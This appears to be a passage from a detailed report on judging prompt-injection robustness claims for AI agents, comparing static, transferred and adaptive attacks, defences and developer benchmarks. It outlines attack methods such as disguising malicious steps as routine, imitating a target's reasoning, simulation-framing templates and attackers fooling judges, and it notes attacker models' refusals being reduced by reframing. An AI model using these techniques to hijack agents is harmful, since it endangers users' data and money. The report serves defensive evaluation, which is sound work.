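The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the two kinds of attack ran on different sets of cases. The static attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive ones ran on only 40 of these, which the researchers had chosen as vulnerable, because running them on all 420 would have cost too much. Some of the increase could therefore come from easier targets. RETA's low adaptive rates, which average 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models, also rest on few cases, with 7 and 9 successes in 240 runs (six attacks on 40 cases each).

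*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a second new defence that did well against a stronger attacker. The defence reruns the agent with any instructions in outside text toned down, and blocks actions that the agent no longer takes. No static attack succeeded. An adaptive attacker succeeded 6.6% of the time with Gemini 2.5 as the agent, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against rival defences. The researchers were testing their own defence, so an outside team might find more weaknesses. The 6.6% is still more informative than the 0%, because the adaptive attacker knew how AttriGuard worked.

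Progent is a possible exception to the pattern. It checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do, so it can stop an attack without recognising the malicious text. A language model writes the rules and can loosen them as the agent works, so an attacker can try to fool that model. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) wrote an attack that disguised the malicious action as a routine step so that the model might permit it.

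| Type of task | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack messages | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one, which may mean that it was a weak attack. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the disguise also made the instruction less forceful, so the agent was less likely to follow it. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked better, and taking the higher success rate for each type of task gives an average of about 4.8%. The office tasks add no evidence either way, because the agent ignored the injections even without Progent.

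The test was also only partly adaptive. The researchers knew how Progent worked, but they used a single handmade template and didn't revise it after each failure. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly weak open model, and it faced only eight user tasks of each type. Three repeats gave similar results, but they used the same tasks, so they don't show how Progent would do on others. The study hasn't been peer-reviewed, and its authors' company, LaunchSafe, is building security tools on the same approach.

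Progent's inventors also found low attack success rates, about 0.5% to 4.2%, in their own adaptive tests with GPT-4o. Progent may have held up better than the 12 broken defences because an attacker who fools the agent still has to reach the goal through permitted actions. However, nobody in the LaunchSafe study tried an attack designed to use only those actions. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL, a defence that plans the agent's actions before reading outside text, because their attacks could not have succeeded in most of the chosen scenarios. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that defences which limit actions will fail as badly as the 12 did, but it is too early to trust Progent's low rates against a skilled attacker.

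Defending the agent with Progent reduced the share of user tasks it finished under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

### Training against the attacker used in the test

Even an adaptive test can overstate security if the developer trained the model against the same attacker, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red.

He, Wang and colleagues show that the benefit of such training can be narrow. They trained Qwen3-4B on attacks from an automated attacker that had itself been trained with reinforcement learning. The average success rate of unfamiliar static attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the rate for one family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. An adaptive search still succeeded 40.0% of the time, down from 57.5%. The attacker had found two templates that worked and kept varying them, so the model was trained on little else.

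OpenAI designed GPT-Red to avoid this problem. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about OpenAI's browser agent, had already described an automated attacker trained by reinforcement learning. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and learned by attacking a varied group of models while they trained to resist it. In early experiments with a single defending model, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. GPT-Red earned a reward when an injection worked, and the defending models earned one when they resisted and finished the user's task. Training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

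In each scenario, GPT-Red could alter one tool result or a few files, and it could test its text on the target a limited number of times before submitting a final version. When GPT-Red found a new kind of attack, it tried many versions to see which worked best in a given scenario, according to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026).

*GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of its attacker GPT-Red, reports that it beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios copied from the Gray Swan competition, compared with 13% for human attackers. GPT-Red also discovered attacks that imitate the target's reasoning, so that the target mistakes the attacker's claims for conclusions it has already reached. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

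OpenAI kept some material out of GPT-5.6's training to use for testing. It sorted a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all the agentic coding data.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | What was new to the model | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, datasets and coding tasks | The texts or the type of task | From just above 50% to 89%, depending on the set |
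| GPT-Red in the copied competition scenarios | The scenarios | Over 96% |
| Human attacks from the original competition | The scenarios and the attackers | 100%, after correcting one grading error |

The first row contains the model's worst results, which are perhaps the most useful. OpenAI chose some of those attacks for their strength, so the results don't estimate the success rate of a typical attack. But they show that when the attacks were strong enough or the tasks unfamiliar, GPT-5.6 remained vulnerable to the attacker that had helped train it. Wallace and colleagues add that grading errors keep some scores below 100%.

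The perfect score against human attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because people wrote those attacks in 2025 for older models and nobody revised them for GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could adapt its attacks in the same scenarios, and a little under 4% succeeded, which is consistent with the 3.77% quoted earlier for GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers most need to know how the model handles an adaptive attacker that is new to it, and none of the three tests used one.

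OpenAI shows GPT-Red's success rate falling steadily from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6, but it had used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train those models too. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to attacks like GPT-Red's.

Still, a model's resistance to GPT-Red should give it some protection against other attackers. Another research team independently discovered the attacks that imitate a model's reasoning, so GPT-Red finds at least some of the same weaknesses as outsiders. It had less training on attacks that are hidden in images or develop over several messages, so it covers them less well. A company whose agent reads screenshots or holds long conversations should therefore give OpenAI's rates less weight. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* notes that OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, which is a sensible precaution with a model built to attack others but prevents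 outsiders from using it to check the results.

### Finding the level in a system card

System cards rarely name the level of attack, but the description of the test often reveals it.

| Level | Signs in the card | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Static | A public benchmark or a set of known attacks; a single score | OpenAI's connectors test for GPT-5.5 |
| Transferred | Attacks from a past competition, or ones developed on other models | Gray Swan's selected attacks on GPT-6 Astra |
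| Adaptive | An attacker that sees the tested system's responses and tries again | Anthropic's browser test of Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Informed adaptive | An attacker that also knows the safeguards or receives their verdicts | The test of AttriGuard |

An attack described as "adaptive" may not have been adapted to the product tested. The attacker may have adapted it to the bare model without seeing the product's safeguards, in which case the product's figure comes from transferred attacks. A success rate over many attempts doesn't prove that the attacker adapted either, since a tester can run 100 fixed texts. The developer should report in the card what the attacker saw after each failure and what it was allowed to change.

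OpenAI's 0.21% attack success rate for Astra comes from GPT-Red, which can revise its attacks, but the rate is an average over single queries and doesn't show whether GPT-Red did so. The reader should record the level of adaptation as unclear and ask OpenAI. Nasr and colleagues list xAI's model card for Grok 4 among the works that rely on fixed sets of attacks, so a low rate there is weak evidence that the model would resist a determined attacker.

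The reader should also check whether the card mentions the attacker in its account of the model's training. If it does, the card should say what the developer held out from training: the texts, the scenarios, the type of task or the attacker itself. Holding out the attacker gives the strongest evidence. If the card doesn't mention training, the reader shouldn't assume that the attacker was new to the model.

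### Whether adaptive tests are practical

Tests by Nasr and colleagues suggest that an attacker often needs few tries. In scenarios where their search for a working attack succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Developers can reasonably object that adaptive tests are expensive, and the cost forced He, Wang and colleagues to cut 420 cases to 40. But a company with the money to train GPT-Red can afford a search of this length.

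Standardising the tests is harder, because an adaptive attacker writes different texts for each system. The result of a single run also depends partly on luck, and human attackers vary in skill and effort. Testers can instead standardise the procedure by giving the same attacker the same budget and information each time and repeating the runs. Narisetty and colleagues propose a protocol along these lines for defences that limit an agent's actions. The attacker knows the defence's rules, and the tester reports how many attacks succeed, how many user tasks the agent finishes and how often it asks for approval.

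An automated attacker can also learn to fool the judge without achieving its goal, which would make the system look less secure than it is. Nasr and colleagues saw this happen in one of their tests and checked all their successful attacks by hand.

Another objection is that informed attackers are unrealistic. AttriGuard raises it about its own test, in which the attacker knew the user's exact task and could watch the agent work. Few criminals will know that much, so the measured rate probably overstates how often real attacks would succeed. But the attack on the vending machine needed only a description of the agent and a good simulation, and a company can't count on keeping either from a serious attacker.

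Static tests are still worth running because they are easy to repeat after every update, and a high success rate is a clear warning. If a developer reports only a low static rate, a buyer could ask for an adaptive test on a small sample. By the rule of three, no successes in 40 scenarios would give an upper limit of 7.5% on the success rate, compared with about 0.7% for 420 scenarios. The smaller test would still be more useful to a buyer worried about determined attackers, because its limit would apply to attackers who change their approach when an attack fails.

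## Estimating how strong the attacker was

Two developers can both use an adaptive attacker, allow it the same number of attempts, and still run tests of very different difficulty. One attacker may be a small model that is told only whether each attempt worked. The other may be a leading model that gets a full record of what the target did and has practised on similar systems. If both tests produce an attack success rate of 2%, the second result is much better evidence of security.

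An attacker's strength depends on five main factors: the number of attempts, the capability of the attacking model, the feedback it gets after each attempt, what it knows from earlier successes, and the skill and hours of any people involved. A developer that publishes only the number of attempts leaves out most of what determined how hard the test was.

### One target and several attackers

The Google DeepMind study of agent swarms provides the clearest evidence, because Kurakin and colleagues changed one part of the attacker's effort at a time. They built 100 synthetic scenarios in which the attacker controls part of the last tool result the agent reads and tries to trigger a usually harmless action that the user never requested.

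The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents, in eight teams of two, that worked together on each scenario. Each agent could test 20 texts on the target, so the group had up to 320 queries per scenario. The researchers switched off the safeguards around the Gemini models, so the Gemini results are for the models alone. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each target resisted the first 150 queries. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are open-weight models from other developers.

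| Target | 3.6 Flash attacking | 3.7 Flash attacking | 3.8 Flash attacking | Argon attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 13% | 11% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 9% | 7% | 5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 7% | 7% | 1% |

Argon resisted every attack by Google's three Flash models, so Google could have reported a perfect score if it had tested only with those. When Argon attacked another copy of itself, resistance fell to 87% after 150 queries and 66% after all 320. The attack success rate for the same model in the same scenarios was therefore 0%, 13% or 34%, depending on the attacker and the number of queries. With Argon as the attacker, the rate was still rising when the test ended.

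Checking that an attacker works on weaker targets is worthwhile, because one that never succeeds may be broken. But success against weak models doesn't show that an attacker is strong enough to test a resistant one. As the attacker, 3.6 Flash broke between 83% and 92% of scenarios against itself, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and none against Argon.

Argon's success against itself is probably not due to models being unusually good at finding their own weaknesses. Argon was also by far the best attacker against 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, and each Flash model resisted its own attacks about as well as, or better than, attacks from the other two Flash models.

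A newer version isn't reliably a stronger attacker. Across all the targets, 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash were equally effective on average, and 3.8 Flash was only slightly better. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that models that are good at prompt injection also tend to be good at other kinds of hacking. Argon scored 87.4% on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while the four other attackers they compared scored between 22.3% and 54.4%.

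That suggestion is plausible, but five attackers is a small sample, and some figures differ between the paper's tables. When 3.8 Flash attacks 3.6 Flash, resistance is 11% in one table and 17% in another. If 11% is right, 3.8 Flash did about as well as GLM-5.3, which scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench. The paper also gives Argon's resistance to 3.8 Flash as both 100% and 99.1%, and a single run through 100 scenarios can't produce 99.1%. These discrepancies are far too small to explain the drop from 100% to 87%.

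Few criminals could use the study's strongest attacker today, because it was Argon running without its safety classifiers. But anyone can download Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, and each successfully attacked Argon in about 3% of scenarios. For a company worried about criminals with no special access, 3% is probably a more relevant result from this test than 13%, at least until somebody releases a stronger open-weight model.

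None of these rates estimates how often users would be harmed, because most of the attacker's goals were harmless. A smaller test in the same study used AgentDojo, where the goals are malicious. With GLM-5.3 attacking, the swarm broke 3.6 Flash in only 6 of 80 scenarios, compared with about 89% of the time in the synthetic scenarios. The AgentDojo test also left the safeguards on and allowed only 25 queries, so the type of goal may explain only part of the difference. Still, the 89% could be a very poor forecast for a finished product.

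### What the attacker sees and remembers

Many models reason in writing before they act, and an attacker who can read this reasoning may learn why an attempt failed. Kurakin and colleagues tested this with 3.8 Flash as the attacker. Showing it the target's reasoning lowered Argon's resistance from 100% to 92% and 3.8 Flash's own from 73% to 61%. The other two targets' resistance fell by only two percentage points each, which could be chance. An attacker can always run an open-weight model on their own computer and read its reasoning, so a rate measured with the reasoning hidden may be too optimistic for such a model.

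Other kinds of feedback also help, because an attacker told only that an attempt failed has to guess whether it came close. In the DeepMind study, the attacker received a score that gave partial credit when the target chose the right action but got some details wrong. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, could sometimes see the target's whole run, the probabilities it assigned to words, and comments from models acting as judges.

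Letting the attacker keep what it learned mattered more than showing it the target's reasoning. After a success, the system could record the strategy and give it to the agents working on later scenarios. The table shows how often the target, 3.8 Flash, resisted 150 queries. The paper doesn't label the two rows as attackers, but they must be, because 73% and 34% match the results for those attackers in the earlier table.

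| Attacker | No stored strategies | Strategies stored in advance | Started with none, learned during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35% | 34% | 5% |

Strategies stored in advance helped the weaker attacker but made almost no difference to Argon. Learning during the test helped both attackers, and cut the target's resistance to Argon from 35% to 5%. The stored strategies came from attacks on an older Gemini model, so they may have been less useful than what the attackers learned from the actual target. Argon may also have been better at finding strategies worth keeping.

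Most tests start the attacker afresh in each scenario, which keeps the results separate and makes them easier to analyse. But a criminal who has found an attack that works will use it again, so the 5% is more relevant to a persistent criminal than the 35%. The 5% is harder to interpret, though, because it averages over early scenarios, when the attacker knew little, and late ones, when it knew a lot. A longer test might have produced an even lower figure.

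Training is another way to give an attacker knowledge. *PISmith* (2026) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning and tested on a model trained to resist injections. Training the attacker on more varied material raised its first-attempt success rate from 87% to 99%. With ten attempts, the rate was 100% with or without the more varied material, so a developer that reported only the ten-attempt rate would have missed the improvement.

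### How long the attacker keeps trying

A defence can hold for thousands of attempts and then fail suddenly, so a short test can miss its weakness. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) ran attacks for up to 500 rounds of ten attempts each. It tested direct injection, in which a user tries to make a chatbot reveal three secrets from its system prompt. The numbers therefore don't apply to an agent reading a malicious web page, where the attacker would rarely get so many tries at one victim.

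Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the attacker and the target, with its safety filters off. After each round, the attacker reworked its best attempts, looked for patterns in the target's replies, and tried some new approaches. The researchers scored leaks from 0 to 1 and counted a defence as broken at 0.9, which normally meant that all three secrets had leaked.

| Defence | Round in which it broke | Attempts by the end of that round |
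|---|---|---|
| Screening the user's messages | 39 | 390 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 | 490 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 | 840 |
| Ranking instructions by priority | 247 | 2,470 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 | 2,770 |

None of the five defences had broken after 25 rounds. By then, the one that lasted longest had leaked a phrase from its instructions once in 250 attempts and had leaked no secrets, so a tester who stopped there would have passed it. A tester who used the full DeepMind limit of 320 queries would also have stopped before any of the five broke.

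Deep and colleagues warn that tests of fewer than 50 to 100 rounds risk greatly overestimating a defence. Their own results suggest this minimum is too low, since the two strongest defences lasted more than twice as long. The exact rounds in which the defences failed are uncertain, though, because the researchers appear to have run each of these campaigns once, and luck could have made any of them end much earlier or later.

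The paper's main conclusion is that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, while a filter that checks replies for secrets never failed in 15,000 attempts. However, a combination of all the defences except the filter survived all 500 rounds without revealing a secret. It leaked 23 times in 5,000 attempts, but no attempt scored above 0.1. The filter blocks replies that contain text from the system prompt, and the scoring program looks for almost the same thing. The researchers acknowledge that both would have missed a secret written in code. They also work largely for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends its product.

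A weak attacker can make a model look resistant. In one of the study's comparisons, with no added defence, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed everything within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak. Each model was attacking itself, so the attackers differed as well as the targets. Deep and colleagues attribute the gap to Claude's built-in resistance, but Claude may also be worse at attacking or less willing to try, and the test can't separate these explanations. Using the same attacker on all three models would have been a better test.

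### Which automated attackers work on larger models

A model used as the attacker can refuse to write attacks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that GPT-5-mini often did so because of its safety training, and about 47% of its runs ended in a refusal or an empty text. That share fell to about 23% after the researchers presented the work as a security assessment and penalised texts that the target refused to follow. A developer that skipped these steps could report a low attack success rate simply because its attacker had declined to attack.

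The study's main aim was to compare two automated methods on 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The first, a gradient method, uses the target's internals to choose small changes to a text, often producing near-gibberish. In the second, an attacking model writes a text in ordinary language, then uses the target's reply to try to improve the text. This method needs no access to the target's internals.

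Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the attacking model succeeded 44.6% of the time when it wrote a separate text for each combination, compared with 23.0% for the gradient method. It also took less time, about 0.6 hours per run instead of 1.5. When the researchers replaced the gradient method's calculated changes with random ones, the attack worked about as well, so access to the model's internals had helped the attacker very little.

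On GPT-5, the attacking model succeeded less than 5% of the time. The gradient method needs the model's weights, which OpenAI keeps private, so Hofer and colleagues reused attack texts developed on small open models. These succeeded less than 1% of the time. In a separate test, the most promising texts from Qwen3-4B succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Resistance to gradient attacks developed on a small model of another family is therefore very weak evidence that a developer's model is robust.

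The strength of the attacking model mattered most when the attacker didn't know what the user would ask. Hofer and colleagues had the attacker write a single text meant to work across many tasks, as someone planting an attack in a public web page might do. Against GPT-5, this text succeeded 0.4% of the time when GPT-5-mini wrote it and 4.7% of the time when GPT-5 wrote it. When the attacker could tailor the text to a known task, using GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini raised the rate only from 2.8% to 4.5%.

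GPT-5 is now an old model to use as an attacker. The DeepMind results suggest the general finding still holds, because the swarm also relies on language models that write, test and revise ordinary text, and it can break the newest Gemini model.

### Counting the work of human attackers

Studies disagree about whether people or automated attackers are stronger. In the 2025 tests of twelve defences by Nasr and colleagues, people as a group beat an automated search. More recently, Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 scenarios copied from the Gray Swan competition. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human competitors when it wrote a single attack. It did better when it could query the target first, and GPT-Red did better still.

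Automated attackers improved between the two studies, which explains some of the disagreement. The way researchers count human effort probably explains some of it too. Nasr and colleagues pooled the successes of several hundred people, while a rate averaged over all competitors includes many beginners.

A statement that "human experts" tested a product is hard to use without the number of people, their experience and the hours they spent. Ten specialists working 50 hours each and 500 volunteers working one hour each both provide 500 hours, but they would probably find different attacks. The specialists have time to study the product, while the volunteers bring more ideas and may include someone with an unusual talent for this work.

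Readers should also check whether the human attackers targeted the current product. Kurakin and colleagues note that fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from the Gray Swan competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But those attacks were reused, not developed against the models being tested, and GPT-5.6's perfect score against old human attacks has the same weakness.

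### Why a count of successful attacks says little

Developers sometimes support a claim of security by reporting the number of successful attacks they found and trained against, often in the thousands. This number is a poor measure of effort because it depends heavily on how weak the target was and how often the attacker repeated itself. An excellent attacker may spend a month on a very secure system and find nothing.

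In the experiment described earlier, for example, 7,132 attacks trained a weaker defence than 4,282 did. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected the larger set with PISmith and the smaller one with a tool called RL-Hammer. PISmith looked like the better attacker, since it broke 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and RL-Hammer broke 33.39%. But the model retrained on PISmith's attacks was hijacked on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the model retrained on RL-Hammer's.

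The researchers repeated the comparison with a second small model and a second training method, making four versions. The larger set produced the weaker defence in three of them. Only the gap between 19 and 11 was large, and the other three versions differed by one or two tasks out of 40, so the experiment doesn't show that more attacks generally make a defence worse.

A strong attacker can also produce a large collection. The researchers' own tool found the most attacks on the first model, 8,299, and trained the strongest defence in all four versions. It earned an extra reward for successful attacks that used a new strategy. To measure variety, He and colleagues had a language model rate how well the strategies in each collection explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. The collections from the two older tools stopped improving early, while the collection from their own tool kept improving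 for longer. Nobody has checked these ratings against human judgement, as Help Net Security points out, but variety still explains the results better than size does.

An attacker with little variety can also make a system look safer than it is. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash survived an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the attacker had to use a specific technique, the model survived in only 36%. The unrestricted attacker could have done better by using that technique every time, but it spent too many attempts on other things.

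Damianakis and Psounis propose reporting coverage, the share of known techniques that produced at least one success. They divide injections into 34 techniques and have their attacker try them systematically. Their attacker succeeded with more than 90% of the techniques against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, while no rival exceeded 65%. One rival had a higher attack success rate for the same amount of computing, so the attacker that succeeds most often isn't always the one that finds the most weaknesses. A developer trying to fix a model needs to know both the success rate and the coverage.

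Coverage is measured against a list of known techniques, so it misses any that nobody has discovered. It also counts a technique that worked once the same as one that works nearly every time. It is most useful alongside the attack success rate, as a sign of whether the attacker tried a wide range of techniques or kept repeating the same ones.

### What a developer should disclose

A developer can describe the effort behind a test without publishing any attacks.

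| Part of the effort | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Attempts | The maximum per scenario, and the success rate at several smaller numbers |
| Attacking model | Its name, version and reasoning setting, any special training, and how often it refused |
| Feedback | Whether it saw the target's replies, actions, reasoning or scores after each attempt |
| Earlier knowledge | Which systems it had practised on, and whether it kept lessons between scenarios |
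| People | How many, with what experience, for how many hours and with what tools |
| Variety | How many distinct techniques it tried, and how many worked |

*Fair ASR* (2026), a study of jailbreaks, is a good model for the first row. It gives every attack the same maximum number of calls to the target and plots the success rate at each number of calls up to that maximum. It also reports the average number of calls used, counting each failed search as having used the maximum. That average is helpful for comparing two tests with the same maximum, but otherwise misleading. If most searches fail, raising the maximum from 100 to 1,000 calls will sharply increase the average even though the target is no harder to break.

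Attempts also differ in how much computing they take. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that one attempt takes 0.6 seconds on a graphics processor with their attacker and 2.9 to 14.5 seconds with the three others they compare it to, including any training. They therefore compare attackers at equal computing time instead of equal numbers of attempts. Equal computing time is the fairer basis for choosing an attacker, but a buyer comparing products mainly needs to know that both products faced the same attacker.

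Running the same program on two systems doesn't guarantee equal effort, since a search can find a strong attack on one by luck and get stuck on the other. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026), which compares ways of presenting untrusted text to a model, deals with this by repeating the search. Three attacking models each run six separate searches against every version, and the best text from each search is then tested on 60 new items. The researchers admit that the attackers may still have biases that favour one version, but 18 searches per version make it much less likely that the result is due to luck.

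Developers have a legitimate reason to keep their best attackers private, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red. Kurakin and colleagues complain that this makes nearly all adaptive attacks impossible to reproduce when a new model comes out. The only reproducible one they found, in a public framework called Prompt Siren, broke 2 of 80 scenarios in a test where their own attacker broke 6. As a compromise, each developer could run its private attacker on the same few open-weight models and publish the results, so that outsiders could compare the attackers without getting access to them. The comparison would still depend on which models were attacked. The set should include the most resistant ones available, because 3.6 Flash and Argon look nearly equal when they attack Kimi K3 but very different when they attack 3.8 Flash.

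If a developer discloses none of this, a low rate shows only that some attacker, possibly a weak one, usually failed. A high rate is still informative because stronger attackers would presumably do at least as well.

### Why the figures age

A published attack success rate measures how a fixed model fared against the attackers available at the time. The model may stay in use for a year or more while attackers improve. Argon's perfect record against the Flash models would have been accurate when published, but it would have become out of date as soon as anyone attacked Argon with an equally capable model.

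OpenAI had a similar experience. It had trained several models against early versions of GPT-Red, but the finished GPT-Red could still find working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. When OpenAI released those models, some had looked fairly secure against the attackers it had at the time.

A low attack success rate goes out of date sooner than a high one. If a weak attacker can break a system today, a stronger one will be able to break it next year, unless the developer changes the system. But a low rate can become wrong even if the system stays the same, because attackers improve. This is a reason to list the date and the attacking model next to any low rate in a comparison, and to give that rate less weight once a much stronger attacking model is available.

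Developers can slow this ageing by rerunning old tests with new attackers and publishing the results for models that customers still use. Google DeepMind describes its aim as making attacks harder and costlier, not impossible, and only repeated testing can show whether an attack that was expensive last year still is. A company signing a long contract for an agent could ask the developer to repeat the test whenever it releases a more capable model, using that model as the attacker.

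## Reading tables in which one developer tests its rivals

A developer can avoid the problem of unequal attackers by running the same attacks on its own models and its competitors'. Anthropic has published several such tables, and Schneier and The Decoder both quoted the one in its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5. That table puts Anthropic's models far ahead of its competitors', which is the result Anthropic would have wanted. The table may still be accurate, but a reader needs to know where the attacks came from and which conditions helped which side.

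### The competition behind the tables

In March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues described a Gray Swan competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models over three weeks for $40,000 in prizes. The attackers usually had to hide the hijack from the user.

To treat the models equally, Gray Swan hid their names from participants, turned reasoning off for all but three of them, and asked developers to switch off any filters that normally ran on their endpoints. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were 1.0% and 1.3%, and OpenAI's models also did much better than most. General ability explained little of the variation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a test of difficult science questions, but Kimi K2's attack success rate was 4.8%, a little over half of Gemini's.

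The rule about concealment makes the spread look wider than it would to a reader who cares only about harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro met the conditions on the final answer in about half of the cases where it took the harmful action, but Opus 4.5 did so in only 24%. Working backwards from the published rates, Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, compared with Gemini's 16%. Gemini's published rate is 17 times as high as that of Opus 4.5, but its rate of harmful actions is only about eight times as high. (This is approximate, because a few scenarios used only one of the two checks.)

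The 13 rates also come from different attacks. Participants chose which model and scenario to work on, and the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. Three models couldn't read images, so they weren't tested on the computer use scenarios, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had its worst result, 16.2%.

Several of the competing developers helped set up the competition. Anthropic proposed it and made suggestions about the design, Meta helped develop the scenarios, and OpenAI commented on the paper. The British AI Security Institute and CAISI advised on the scoring and the scenarios. Google, whose model did worst, has no author on the paper, but that is weak evidence of unfairness because participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

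Gray Swan sells security products, which gives it a reason to make agents in general look vulnerable, but no obvious reason to favour one developer. Its announcement of the results, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration of those products.

### Which attacks carry over

Gray Swan also checked whether attacks that had beaten one model would beat the others. It selected up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran them against every model. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL 235B, 51% against Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% against Opus 4.5. Qwen and Nova therefore did worse in this test than Gemini, which had been the most vulnerable model in the competition.

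Attacks that had beaten strong models also worked well on weak ones, but the reverse was rarely true. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL succeeded 0% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 1% of the time against Sonnet 4.5.

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that anyone who cracks the most robust model can probably crack all the others. That may be too strong, because the sample of 44 is small and participants who developed an attack on weaker models before trying it on Opus 4.5 would have produced the same pattern. The researchers acknowledge that reusing attacks this way may have inflated the transfer rates.

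The pattern matters to anyone who builds a test from old attacks, because the results depend on which models the attacks came from. Of the 2,679 attacks, 344 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 came from Opus 4.5. If a set comes mostly from weak models, many of its attacks have little chance against a strong one, so strong models will have attack success rates close to zero.

A model also looks worse if the test includes attacks that were collected because they had succeeded against it. The 2.5% rate for Opus 4.5 represents about 67 successes. At least half of the 44 attacks collected from it worked again, which accounts for at least 22 of the 67. Without those 44 attacks, its rate would have been at most about 1.7%.

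### From a competition to a fixed benchmark

Anthropic's table uses a newer set of attacks, which Anthropic introduced in its Claude Sonnet 5 card. The attacks come from a later competition with 28 new scenarios in coding, computer use and tool use. Its targets included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, neither of which was in the first competition. Participants tried to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or spending the user's money.

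The benchmark contains 1,130 attacks, about 40 per scenario, that had worked well across the target models, with duplicates removed. A fixed set has an important advantage over a competition because every model faces the same texts, but the attacks are reused from earlier attempts and don't adapt to the model being tested.

Choosing attacks that transfer between models favours those that exploit shared weaknesses. In the first competition, the clearest example was a template that presented the agent's situation as a simulation. With small changes, it worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. The selection leaves out attacks that work on only one model, which may be the most useful to a criminal who has chosen a target.

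The selection is also biased against the models that participants attacked in the competition, because the attacks had to work on those models to be chosen. Anthropic therefore warns that the rates for Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aren't directly comparable with the others.

### The table in the Opus 5 card

Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts. The last column below multiplies that chance by 28, the number of scenarios. If all scenarios count equally, the result is the average number of scenarios an attacker would break with 15 attempts at each.

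| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts | Scenarios broken out of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% | 0.6 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% | 1.7 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% | 8.5 |
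| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% | 12.3 |

In the last column, Muse Spark beats Sol by one scenario, and Opus 5 beats Mythos 5 by a small fraction of a scenario. These gaps are too small to justify choosing one model over the other.

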